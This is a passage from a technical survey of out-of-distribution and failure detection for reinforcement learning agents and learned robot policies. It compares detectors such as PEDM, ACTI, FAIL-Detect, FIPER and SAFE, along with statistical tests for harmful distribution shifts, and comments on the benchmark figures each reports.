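| Constant added to the action | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Different body mass | 0.56 | 0.72 |
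| Extra outside force | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The dynamics-change table also leaves out CartPole, where PEDM had scored at least 0.90 on every severe change. It lists DEXTER at 0.85 and 0.88 for changed body mass on Reacher, but Nasvytis and colleagues reported 0.71 and 0.73. The higher numbers are identical to those for another task in the same table, so they may be in the wrong columns because of a copying error. DEEDEE is still an attractive replacement for DEXTER, but its results don't justify dropping PEDM when large changes in the physics are the main concern.

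### Testing the rewards

All of these detectors can flag harmless changes. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) instead tests the rewards directly, without needing a model of the environment or access to the policy.

The difficulty is that rewards within an episode are neither independent nor identically distributed. A robot may earn steady rewards at the start of every episode and erratic ones at the end. A plain average treats both parts alike and lets the erratic part drown out a small drop elsewhere. If rewards follow a joint bell curve with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and a fault lowers them all by the same amount, the most powerful test gives the steps the weights

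$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers each by 1. The plain average drops by only 0.2 of its standard deviation, while the weighted sum drops by 1.0 of its own. The plain average would need about 25 times as many episodes to give equally strong evidence.

Greenberg and Mannor report that their test was often orders of magnitude more powerful than standard tests. They control false alarms with a bootstrap, which resamples recorded data to estimate how often the test would raise an alarm when nothing is wrong.

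Testing rewards gives little warning in a task like CartPole, where the agent earns one point per step until the pole falls, because the reward stays the same until then. Outside a simulator, the reward may not be calculated at all.

### Normal episodes that look anomalous

Most of the experiments so far compared scores from before a change with scores from after it in the same episode. The benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) shows that this comparison can be misleading. Its test task is LunarLander, in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. The early steps of an episode, when the craft is high above the ground, differ from the later ones, when it is landing or has landed. A detector's scores may therefore rise during every episode, even if the physics and sensors stay the same.

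In one test, the last two-thirds of normal episodes were labelled "anomalous". A useful detector should have an AUROC of 0.5 on this test. A method that measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart scored 0.81, and several others, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

Their solution is to run each episode twice from the same random seed, once with a fault and once without, and compare the scores at the same step. If the fault begins at step 166, for example, they compare the score at step 300 of the faulty episode only with the score at step 300 of the normal one. This lowered the trajectory method's average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, and PEDM's from 0.94 to 0.87. The results of Danesh and Fern and of Nasvytis and colleagues may be partly inflated for the same reason. The test with a stream of pure noise should be unaffected, because nothing in it changes during an episode.

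OOD-RL-Bench compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, and a simple detector based on statistics of recent readings came second with 0.84. Random noise, missing readings and scrambled sensors were easy, with a best AUROC of at least 0.998 for each. The hardest faults were these:

- Delayed observations, where the best AUROC was 0.70. A reading from a few steps ago still looks plausible.
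- A change in the physics that applies only while the main engine fires, where the best was 0.64.

PEDM was also the slowest to raise an alarm, with an average delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334, compared with 49 for the detector based on recent statistics. PEDM's threshold was the highest score on any held-out normal step, and most faulty steps scored below it. These results come from one policy and 20 episodes per fault, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

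### A forward model against a forward-and-reverse contrast

In November 2026 the same researchers published a larger test, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. It dealt with a weakness of prediction errors, which can be large simply because a step is hard to predict, as when a robot's foot hits the ground. Their detector, ACTI, uses two models. The forward model $q_f$ predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the reverse model $q_r$ works out the current state from the next state and the action. ACTI compares them:

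$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

If a step is equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out. ACTI then measures how far $i_t$ is from its normal average at that point in an episode, divides that distance by the normal standard deviation at that point, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

The main comparison covered six tasks, ten separately trained policies per task, and four kinds of fault: noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in all the readings, and a stuck motor or engine. These are some of the averages, with time per step measured on saved episodes:

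| Detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11.1 | 0.0017 ms |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 | 0.22 ms |
| Single forward model, no smoothing | 0.911 | 11.8 | 0.0006 ms |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 46.4 | 18 ms |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 131.8 | 18 ms |
| CUSUM on the raw readings | 0.740 | 182.5 | 0.0026 ms |

ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM and 0.780 for DEXTER. DEXTER takes 18 milliseconds per step, which would leave a robot that makes 50 decisions a second only 2 milliseconds per decision for everything else.

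The reverse model was unnecessary. A version with only the forward model and the same calibration and averaging had an AUROC 0.002 higher, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. It also raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner and had a significantly better area under the precision-recall curve. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the forward-only version over their main proposal. For faults of medium strength, averaging over 20 steps instead of using each step alone added 0.040 to the AUROC. Comparing each score with normal scores at the same point in an episode, instead of with all normal scores, added 0.009.

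Information about the agent's actions added only 0.010. An earlier trial with one policy, which compared steps within the same episode, found a gain of 0.09. The small gain is compatible with the argument that feedback makes actions important, because these policies nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so a model could largely infer the action from the state. Action information might help more with an agent that acts more randomly.

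The delays make the detectors look better than they are, because nearly all the thresholds allowed an alarm on 5% of normal steps. An alarm that went off at random that often would "detect" a fault after about 20 steps. DEXTER+C's delay is much longer partly because its threshold followed a stricter rule, based on the highest sum in each normal episode.

Three of the four faults in the main comparison also involve no feedback, because Mittag and colleagues added them to recordings of normal episodes, so the policy never reacted to the false readings. Only the fourth, a stuck motor or engine, affected what the agent did next. The main comparison excludes changes in the physics because their strength was impossible to control reliably in several tasks. Where these changes could be tested, they were often much harder to detect. When all movements in LunarLander became larger by a constant factor,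 ACTI's AUROC was 0.805 and PEDM's was 0.790. When the same change built up over 200 steps, ACTI's fell to 0.724 and PEDM's to 0.729.

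## Robots that test whether a change in surroundings harms their task

Suppose a robot arm has learned to lift mugs off a table. If someone paints the wall behind it and the arm still lifts mugs as well as before, no alarm is needed. If bowls replace the mugs, it may start to drop things. The detectors for simulated agents mostly measure how unusual the observations are, so they may flag the paint as readily as the bowls. In an example from *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), people demonstrated a task to a robot while the colours of the table and bowl changed slightly between batches. A conformal martingale on the raw images quickly detected the change, although a robot can learn to ignore it.

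It is hard to guess which changes will harm a robot's performance. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that succeeded in about 65% of its grasps. Its success rate stayed about the same when a person stood close to the table, but fell to about 10% when the table's height changed by a few centimetres. In simulated tests from *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?* (2026), one policy's success rate fell from 85.8% to an average of 36.6% across six kinds of change: camera angle, starting state, noise, layout, texture and lighting.

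### A guaranteed limit on the expected cost

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, test the robot's results instead of its observations. In each environment $E$, such as a room or an object to grasp, the policy $\pi$ incurs a cost $C_E(\pi)$ between 0 and 1. If $D$ is the distribution of training environments and $D'$ the distribution of new ones, a shift counts as OOD only if it raises the expected cost:

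$$C_{D'}(\pi) > C_D(\pi).$$

This is narrower than the usual definition. New surroundings that are just as easy for the robot count as in-distribution, however different they look.

Nobody knows $C_D(\pi)$ exactly. The average cost over the $m$ training environments, $C_S(\pi)$, is probably too low, because training chose a policy that does well in them. A PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") adds a margin to correct for this:

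$$C_D(\pi) \le C_S(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{D_2(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\dfrac{2\sqrt m}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}}.$$

Before training, the designer chooses a distribution $P_0$ over policies, such as a Gaussian for each policy parameter. Training turns it into a new distribution $P$, and the robot uses one policy drawn from $P$. The Rényi divergence $D_2$ measures how far $P$ has moved from $P_0$, and the margin in the bound grows with it. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training environments and the policy. Training minimises the entire right-hand side of the bound, which includes both the training cost and this margin.

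Most PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the average loss of many policies drawn from $P$, so the robot would have to run many policies in the new surroundings to check such a bound. Farid and colleagues use a version that applies to the one policy the robot has.

For a grasping policy trained on 500 mugs, the reported bound is 0.1 with $\delta = 0.01$. The formula above can't give a bound this low, because its margin for 500 environments is 0.14 even with no failures in training and $P = P_0$. The formula is derived from a tighter inequality, which gives about 0.04 in the same ideal case and may have been used instead.

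### Two tests for a harmful change

The reported bound is $\bar C = 0.1$. Suppose the arm tries $n$ new objects with an average cost of $C_{S'}$. Both tests rely on Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of $n$ independent costs between 0 and 1 has a probability of at most $e^{-2n\tau^2}$ of exceeding its expected value by $\tau$ or more.

If the change is harmless, the expected cost of a new object is at most $\bar C$. An average that exceeds $\bar C$ by $\tau$ then also exceeds the expected cost by at least $\tau$, which gives a limit on the p-value:

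$$p \le e^{-2n\tau^2}, \qquad \tau = \max(C_{S'} - \bar C,\; 0).$$

The first test raises an alarm if this limit is 0.05 or less. Suppose the cost is 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a successful one. With five failures in ten attempts, $\tau$ is 0.4 and the limit is 0.041, so the test raises an alarm. Four failures would give a limit of 0.165, which is too high for an alarm.

The second test uses the same inequality to estimate how much the expected cost has risen. With probability at least $1-\delta'$, the expected cost of a new object is no more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta')/(2n)}$ below the observed average. Subtracting the bound on the training cost gives

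$$C_{D'}(\pi) - C_D(\pi) \ge C_{S'} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} - \bar C.$$

This inequality can fail only if Hoeffding's bound or the PAC-Bayes bound fails, so it holds with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'$. The test raises an alarm if the right-hand side is positive. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\delta' = 0.04$ and ten attempts, the square root is 0.401. The right-hand side is then −0.001 after five failures, which raises no alarm, and 0.099 after six, which does.

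The tests disagree about five failures because the second test counts the 1% risk of a wrong PAC-Bayes bound toward its 5% limit on false alarms. The p-value test guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% only if the bound is right. With any detector, the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often harmful changes occur, so neither guarantee means that 95% of alarms are correct, although Farid and colleagues describe the second one that way.

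Hoeffding's inequality works for any cost between 0 and 1, but it is needlessly conservative when each attempt either succeeds or fails. If the true failure rate is 10%, the probability of four or more failures in ten attempts is only 1.3%, so an exact binomial test would already raise an alarm at four failures.

The robot can also reverse this reasoning, using a lower bound on the training cost, to declare that its surroundings are no worse than before. If neither declaration is justified, it answers "unknown". With ten attempts and the numbers above, the robot can never declare its surroundings no worse if the policy's training cost is below 0.4, because even ten perfect attempts aren't enough evidence.

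### Mugs, bowls and a drone

Farid and colleagues trained the grasping policy in a simulator, with mugs placed inside a 10-centimetre square. The policy uses a depth image taken from above to choose one grasp. They then widened the square and, in a separate test, replaced the mugs with bowls. In simulation, the alarm came when the square reached 40 centimetres in the first test, and after four bowls in the second.

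The second task was to steer a small drone between cylindrical obstacles. The policy receives a depth image and picks one of several recorded manoeuvres. In simulation, the penalty rises from 0 to 1 as the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle falls from 500 millimetres to 0. Farid and colleagues compared their tests with MSP and the largest logit, using 2,000 sets of ten environments for each level of difficulty.

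In one comparison, four randomly placed obstacles replaced the nine used in training, and the expected cost hardly changed. MSP flagged 100% of the sets and the largest logit 98.6%, while the cost-based tests flagged 0.1%. The comparison is a little unfair to the two older scores, because the distribution had changed. They also raised too many false alarms in environments like those used for training, but they detected small increases in cost more often than the cost-based tests did.

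These are the results on real robots, with ten trials per setting and a 95% confidence requirement:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mugs within a square of up to 40 cm | No alarm |
| Mugs within a 50 cm square | Alarm |
| Bowls instead of mugs | Alarm after three bowls |
| Drone, fewer obstacles | No alarm |
| Drone, smaller gaps between obstacles | No alarm |
| Drone, fan at full power (about 5 metres per second) | Alarm |

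The smaller gaps raised the cost, but the limit on the p-value was 0.19, well above the required 0.05. At the same average cost, the drone would have needed about 18 flights instead of ten to reach 0.05. The wind result is more impressive because wind doesn't appear in a depth image, so no score based only on the policy's output could have detected it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The robot has to act, and sometimes fail, before it can detect a harmful change. That may be acceptable when failure means a dropped mug, but less so when a drone is flying near people. Farid and colleagues suggest testing the robot's predicted performance instead, which would avoid some failures but make the result depend on how accurate the predictions are.

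Small increases in the failure rate take many attempts to detect. If the grasping policy's failure rate rises to 20%, an observed average of 20% is enough for an alarm only after about 150 attempts. A rise to 50% takes about ten. If the true failure rate rises from 3% to 10%, it still doesn't exceed the bound, so an alarm is unlikely however many attempts the robot makes.

The guarantee also covers only average performance. A new building could make most flights slightly safer but cause a few to crash, without changing the average. The tests assume that the new environments are drawn independently from one distribution. Ten flights through the same room on the same windy afternoon may not meet that assumption.

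Finally, each test is valid only for a number of attempts fixed in advance. The "alarm after three bowls" result comes from a graph that updates after every bowl, and repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative enough that a few extra checks probably do little harm, but a robot that works all year needs a guarantee that holds under repeated checking.

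### A sequential test for a rise in risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, provide such a guarantee for deployed models in general. The user picks a measure of loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A held-out labelled sample gives an upper bound $U$ on the normal expected loss, or risk. After each new labelled input, the method updates a lower bound $L_t$ on the average risk since deployment began, and raises an alarm when

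$$L_t > U + \varepsilon.$$

$L_t$ comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with high probability. If the average risk never exceeds the normal risk by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever giving a false alarm is at most $\delta$, however often the user checks. An ordinary confidence bound doesn't guarantee this. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed one with a 10% error rate as data arrived, the chance of at least one error soon exceeded 10%.

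One test ran a network on handwritten digits with several kinds of damage and a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest damage. In another test, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets miss the right label too often.

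The average error rate since deployment is slow to reflect a recent rise, as is a running total without Page's reset. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate for 1,000 inputs and 25% after that, and the tolerance is a rise of five points. The average doesn't pass 10% until more than 330 further inputs have arrived. Starting a new test at every input fixes this, but the method then guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least $1/\delta$ instead of limiting the probability of ever giving one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shifts as a change-detection problem, and its method detects larger rises in risk sooner.

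The test needs true labels, though they may arrive late. A person has to label a photograph, but a robot arm can often measure for itself whether it lifted a mug. In principle, the test could therefore run on a robot's measured performance after every attempt.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label most of the inputs when true labels are expensive. A few true labels correct the second model's average error, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if that model is poor. In one experiment, with one true label and 15 artificial ones per step, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came around step 760, compared with 800 for the original test. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. Such methods, which include *Sequential Harmful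 Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), also rely on hard-to-check assumptions about the model's errors.

### What to do after an alarm

A drone in flight can't simply decline to answer, as an image classifier can. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that engineers should design the monitor and the fallback together. A delivery drone might land when its monitor flags the camera input as unreliable, but landing on a busy road creates a new danger. The response should also depend on the consequences of an error, since overlooking a rare bird in the distance matters less than overlooking a nearby tree.

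The problem can be divided into three timescales. Within a fraction of a second, the robot has to determine whether it can rely on its current input. Over a whole trip, errors come in clusters. For example, a drone trained on daytime images will keep making mistakes all night, so the monitor has to distinguish an occasional missed object from a lasting problem. Between trips, engineers can retrain the robot on the data it recorded, but it can't store everything, and serious failures are too rare to be the only data worth keeping.

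Some fallbacks are simple, such as having a household robot leave an unfamiliar object alone or compare its planned grasp with one from an older, non-learned method. *SEVI* (2026) sets separate risk and uncertainty thresholds for each task to decide when a learning robot should switch to a recovery behaviour. According to Sinha and colleagues, certifying that a monitor and its fallback are safe together is largely unsolved for systems as complex as a delivery drone.

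Changing the policy itself is harder still. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) trained a controller to make a simulated figure walk from camera images alone, then made the figure's torso three or five times heavier. A Mahalanobis distance on features from a separate pretrained network distinguished normal from changed episodes with an AUROC of at least 0.99. It also worked for torso weights that Zhao hadn't used to calibrate it.

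The controller's total reward was about 26 with the heavier torsos and about 975 when Zhao doubled the damping of the joints, a change it handled well. Retraining the controller on the new conditions lowered its performance under normal conditions by 20 points in one set of tests and 50 in another. Adding one learned correction to every action lowered it by 410 points under normal conditions.

Zhao's own method leaves the controller unchanged and trains a small network for each known kind of change. When the features indicate a change, the matching network adjusts the controller's actions. The method had no significant effect on reward under normal conditions and raised it by 5 to 8 points with the heavier torsos. That gain is statistically clear but of little practical use, because a reward of about 33 still means that performance has collapsed. With weakened motors, the method lowered the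 reward by 17 points, which was close to statistically significant.

An alarm also gives little information about how to correct for the change. In the pretrained features, the different torso weights all looked far from normal but almost identical to each other. Detection was also easy only for large changes. When Zhao only doubled the weight, the reward fell to 40, but the rule for choosing a correction still classified 30% of the moments as normal. The study covers two simulated bodies, so it doesn't establish how hard adaptation is for real robots.

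### Predicting failures before deployment

If repairs after an alarm are this difficult, it helps to find a policy's weaknesses first. Majumdar and colleagues do this with an anomaly score and edited photographs, without running the robot in the new conditions:

1. Take photographs from normal operation and have an image generator change one thing, such as the lighting or the colour of the table. A second model discards poor edits.
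2. Compute the policy's internal features for each edited image, and use their average distance to the nearest training images as the anomaly score.
3. Set the threshold so that the share of normal images flagged equals the policy's normal failure rate. If it succeeds 65% of the time, 35% are flagged.
4. Predict that the success rate after the change will equal the share of edited images that are not flagged.

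The method predicts a robot's success rate from the share of edited images that the detector does not flag, so if it flags 80 of 100, the predicted rate is 20%. No theorem connects an unusual image with a failed grasp, so Majumdar and colleagues tested the method in more than 500 hardware trials. They used two policies and twelve changes, including coloured lights, a rubbish bin and a different table height. The average error in the predicted success rate was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other.

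They describe 0.19 as roughly within the noise of measuring a success rate from about 20 trials, but this seems to overstate the noise. That noise would produce an average error of at most about 0.09, which could account for most of the first policy's error but not the second's. The predicted order of the twelve changes was still useful, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

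For the first policy, they collected about 100 new demonstrations under each of the three changes with the worst predictions: blue light, a blue table and a different table height. After further training, its success rate under these conditions was two to seven times as high. Its success rate also rose two- to fivefold under other colours of light and table, for which they had collected no new demonstrations. Performance under normal conditions improved too. Unlike Zhao, they mixed the new data with the old during training, which may have helped preserve normal performance.

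The method can predict the effects of a change only if someone thinks to test it and it shows up in a photograph. A heavy mug would get the same anomaly score as a light one that looks identical, and the wind that Farid and colleagues detected from the drone's flights would not appear in an edited image.

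## Failure alarms for robot policies learned from demonstrations

The detectors in this section are meant to raise an alarm while a robot is still attempting a task, so that a person can step in. For example, two robot arms that learned to fold a towel from human demonstrations usually succeed, but on one attempt the towel slips halfway through the second fold. A test of average cost, like those in the previous section, would count this as a failure only after the attempt was over.

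The policies in this section learn to imitate the actions in demonstrations. At each decision, the policy takes in camera images and joint positions, generates a plan of, say, 16 actions, carries out the first eight and then plans again. Many build each plan from random noise, using diffusion or a related technique called flow matching, so the same inputs can lead to different plans. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes an instruction, such as "close the drawer", and can attempt tasks that were not in its training data.

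### A threshold that changes during the task

Anomaly scores vary during a run even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that in successful runs the score stays below 4 while a robot's arms approach a towel, but reaches 14 while they grip it. A single threshold for the whole run must be about 14 to avoid false alarms during normal grips. A score of 7 during the approach then raises no alarm, even though the score stayed below 4 during the approach in every successful run.

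A time-varying conformal band sets a separate limit for each moment. To build one from successful runs, an engineer splits them into two groups. The runs in one group give the average score $\mu(t)$ at each time $t$ and a measure of spread $w(t)$. For each run $j$ in the other group, with scores $s_j(t)$, the engineer finds the largest deviation above the average over the whole run:

$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_j(t)-\mu(t)}{w(t)}.$$

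If the second group has $n$ runs and the desired false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, let $h$ be the $k$th smallest of these deviations, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. The threshold is

$$\tau(t) = \mu(t) + h\,w(t).$$

In the towel example, the approach has an average of 2 and a spread of 1, and the grip has an average of 8 and a spread of 3. With $h = 2$, the threshold is 4 during the approach and 14 during the grip.

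A new run crosses the threshold at some moment exactly when its largest deviation exceeds $h$. If the run is successful and comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, the ranking argument behind the conformal p-value applies to the whole run, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. Taking the maximum over time is necessary because a separate 5% limit at each of 100 steps would flag 99% of successful runs if the steps were independent, and still far more than 5% if they were moderately correlated.

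The guarantee covers only successful runs like those used for calibration. It doesn't limit missed failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. As with conformal p-values, a low false-alarm rate requires enough calibration data, here at least 19 runs in the second group for $\alpha = 0.05$. Another weakness is that the band depends on elapsed time rather than progress through the task. If a robot grips the towel 20 steps late, the detector compares its gripping scores with the limits for whatever normally comes next.

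### Learning from successful runs: FAIL-Detect

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which combines this band with scores learned only from successes. They argue that failures are too varied to collect in advance. For example, in a simulated task where a robot puts a square nut on a peg, one policy sometimes dropped the nut early or late, sometimes left it tilted on the peg, and sometimes never picked it up.

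FAIL-Detect is therefore an OOD detector, with successful runs as the familiar data. One of its two best scores, random network distillation (RND), uses a network $g$ with fixed random weights and trains another network $f$ to copy its output on observations $O$ and planned actions $A$ from successful demonstrations. The anomaly score is the copying error:

$$s(O,A) = \lVert g(O,A) - f(O,A)\rVert^2.$$

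The copy should be accurate for familiar inputs and poor for others. The other score, logpZO, uses only the observation, in the form of image features and joint positions:

1. Draw random noise $Z$ from a standard bell curve and mix it with a familiar observation, $O_u = O + u(Z-O)$, where $u$ is between 0 and 1.
2. Train a network $v(O_u,u)$ to predict the difference $Z - O$.
3. For a new observation, compute the noise estimate $\hat Z = O + v(O,0)$.
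4. Use $\lVert\hat Z\rVert^2$ as the anomaly score.

The training objective suggests that $\hat Z$ should be zero for a familiar observation. The noise $Z$ averages zero and is unrelated to the observation $O$, so at $u = 0$ the best prediction of $Z - O$ is $-O$, which makes $\hat Z$ zero. The score then measures the network's error in this prediction, so logpZO may work for much the same reason as RND. Xu and colleagues explain the score differently, saying that $\hat Z$ should resemble a draw from the bell curve when the observation is familiar.

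The tests covered four simulated tasks, in which the camera sometimes moved 10 centimetres during the run, and two tasks for a pair of real Franka arms, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They included both diffusion and flow-matching policies. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, where chance is 50%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the best-performing score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robots. A user would do somewhat worse, because the best score varied between settings and the user has to choose one in advance.

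On average, the best alarms came before a successful run would have finished, which leaves time to stop the robot. But many coincided with a visible mistake, such as the nut slipping from the gripper, so the alarms detected failures more than they predicted them.

Xu and colleagues also tested the band on STAC, an earlier detector that samples 256 plans at every decision and measures how much they differ from the previous plans. STAC adds up these differences over the run and compares the total with a fixed threshold. Because the total keeps growing, it tends to cross the threshold only when a run has gone on for too long. On the nut task, where successful runs took about 151 steps, the average alarm came at step 352 with the fixed threshold and at step 119 with a time-varying band. The band made alarms earlier in all eight simulated settings but lowered a weighted measure of accuracy in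 three.

### Unfamiliar observations and undecided plans: FIPER

A policy may still act correctly when an observation is unfamiliar. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's plans are also uncertain.

For the observations, it applies RND to the policy's own image features. For the plans, it samples a batch of between 30 and 256 and looks at where each would put the robot's hand at each future step. It divides the space into cells and computes the entropy

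$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of plans that put the hand in cell $c$. The uncertainty score is the sum of these entropies over the steps of the plan. If half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, each half in its own cell, the entropy is only 1 bit, even though the plans are far apart. If they spread evenly over eight cells, it is 3 bits. Variance would treat the choice between left and right as a sign of trouble, although either route may be fine.

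FIPER sums each score over a window of recent decisions, so one odd camera image has little effect. It raises an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds. This preserves any limit on false alarms that holds for either score alone, because every joint alarm is also an alarm from each score.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). These are the averages for three kinds of threshold, with the time of the alarm as a share of the time limit:

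| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, conformal | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Time-varying conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Separate limit at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The band caught more failures than the fixed threshold but also raised slightly more false alarms. The headline results, a balanced accuracy of 0.78 and an alarm after 30% of the time limit, come from the separate limits, which have no guarantee for the run as a whole. The band's balanced accuracy was also 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO and 0.68 for STAC. Römer and colleagues chose each method's threshold type and window length based on its results across these same tasks, so all the figures may be a little high.

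Even the band flagged successful runs more often than the target rates, which ranged from 1% to 10%. Many of the test runs took place under changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Training and calibration also used the same runs, although the proof requires separate ones. The real tasks had only ten calibration runs each. Some of these are needed to compute the average, and the rest are too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below 10%.

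### Unfamiliar runs that succeed and familiar runs that fail

Success rates from the three simulated tasks show how far unfamiliarity and failure can diverge. Römer and colleagues changed the conditions in some runs, for example by resizing the blocks or moving the target. Imagine a detector that recognises these changes perfectly and flags every run that contains one. From the success rates and the number of runs, we can work out how well it would predict failure:

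| Task | Failure rate, usual conditions | Failure rate, changed conditions | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 11% | 43% | 92% | 66% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 64% | 83% | 64% |
| Pushing the T | 60% | 71% | 54% | 42% |

The policy succeeded in most of the sorting runs under changed conditions, so this perfect OOD detector would raise a false alarm in two-thirds of the successful runs. In the T-pushing task, the policy often failed under the usual conditions too, so the detector would miss nearly half of the failures.

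Real detectors can do better than the imaginary one because they score each moment of a run rather than its initial conditions. A small error may take a robot from a familiar starting point into a position that no successful run contains. Römer and colleagues found that their scores were higher, on average, in failed runs under the usual conditions than in successful runs under changed ones. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.66 for sorting, compared with 0.63 for the imaginary detector, 0.73 compared with 0.59 for stacking, and 0.71 compared with 0.56 for pushing the T.

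The signs of a problem may also appear late. In the pretzel task, the researchers sometimes rotated the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends. The rotation wasn't visible in the first images, but once the robot had placed one end, the rope sprang back towards its original position. Other failures may never look unfamiliar. A policy can sample one bad plan in an ordinary scene, or act sensibly but too slowly and run out of time.

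### Learning from failures as well: SAFE

The mismatch is worse for VLAs, because engineers expect them to handle new tasks. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) report in *SAFE* that these models typically succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30% to 60% at new ones. An OOD detector could reasonably flag every attempt at a new task, including those that would succeed.

SAFE instead learns what failure looks like inside the policy. It takes the features $e_t$ from the VLA's last layer, just before the model turns them into actions, and passes them to a small network $q$. In the simpler version, the failure score is a running total:

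$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\sigma(q(e_i)),$$

where the sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps each contribution between 0 and 1. Training raises the score at every step of failed runs and lowers it at every step of successful ones. Another version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps. Both use a time-varying conformal band, calibrated on successful runs of the training tasks, and add less than a millisecond per decision.

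Gu and colleagues used three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. The simulated tests held out three of the ten tasks in a benchmark called LIBERO-10, and one of four tasks for each of two robots in another, SimplerEnv. On a real Franka arm, they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held out three. These AUROCs compare failed runs with successful ones:

| Detector | Simulation, training tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, training tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
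|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.809 | 0.696 | 0.804 | 0.603 |
| logpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 | 0.644 | 0.522 |
| RND | 0.746 | 0.660 | 0.620 | 0.458 |

SAFE's advantage in simulation appears mainly on new tasks. On the real arm, every detector lost most of its ability to separate failures from successes when the task was new, and RND did worse than chance. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were so varied that their failures had little in common.

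The other detectors in the table also used examples of failure, so the comparison doesn't show how much those examples help. Each scored a run by how unfamiliar it was relative to successes, minus how unfamiliar it was relative to failures.

Run length can also make such detectors look better than they are. In LIBERO, a successful run stops when the task is finished, but a failed one continues to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would score perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this in their AUROCs by cutting every run of a task to the length of that task's shortest run.

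To measure lead time, people watched the failed runs and marked when they would have intervened. SAFE often raised its alarm earlier than they did. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. An alarm that early can't be a response to a mistake, so the detector may have learned which tasks or starting positions tend to go badly. That is useful for deciding whether to start a run, but it is different from detecting that a run is going wrong. In other failed runs, people saw nothing wrong until time ran out, and SAFE also had difficulty with those.

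### Locating the failure within a run

SAFE gives every step of a failed run the same label, so if a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the successful grasp is also labelled as part of a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) try to find the steps that matter without human labels for each step.

Their method compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest in a successful one, and penalises the detector unless the failed run is ahead by a margin $m$:

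$$L_{\text{between}} = \max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right).$$

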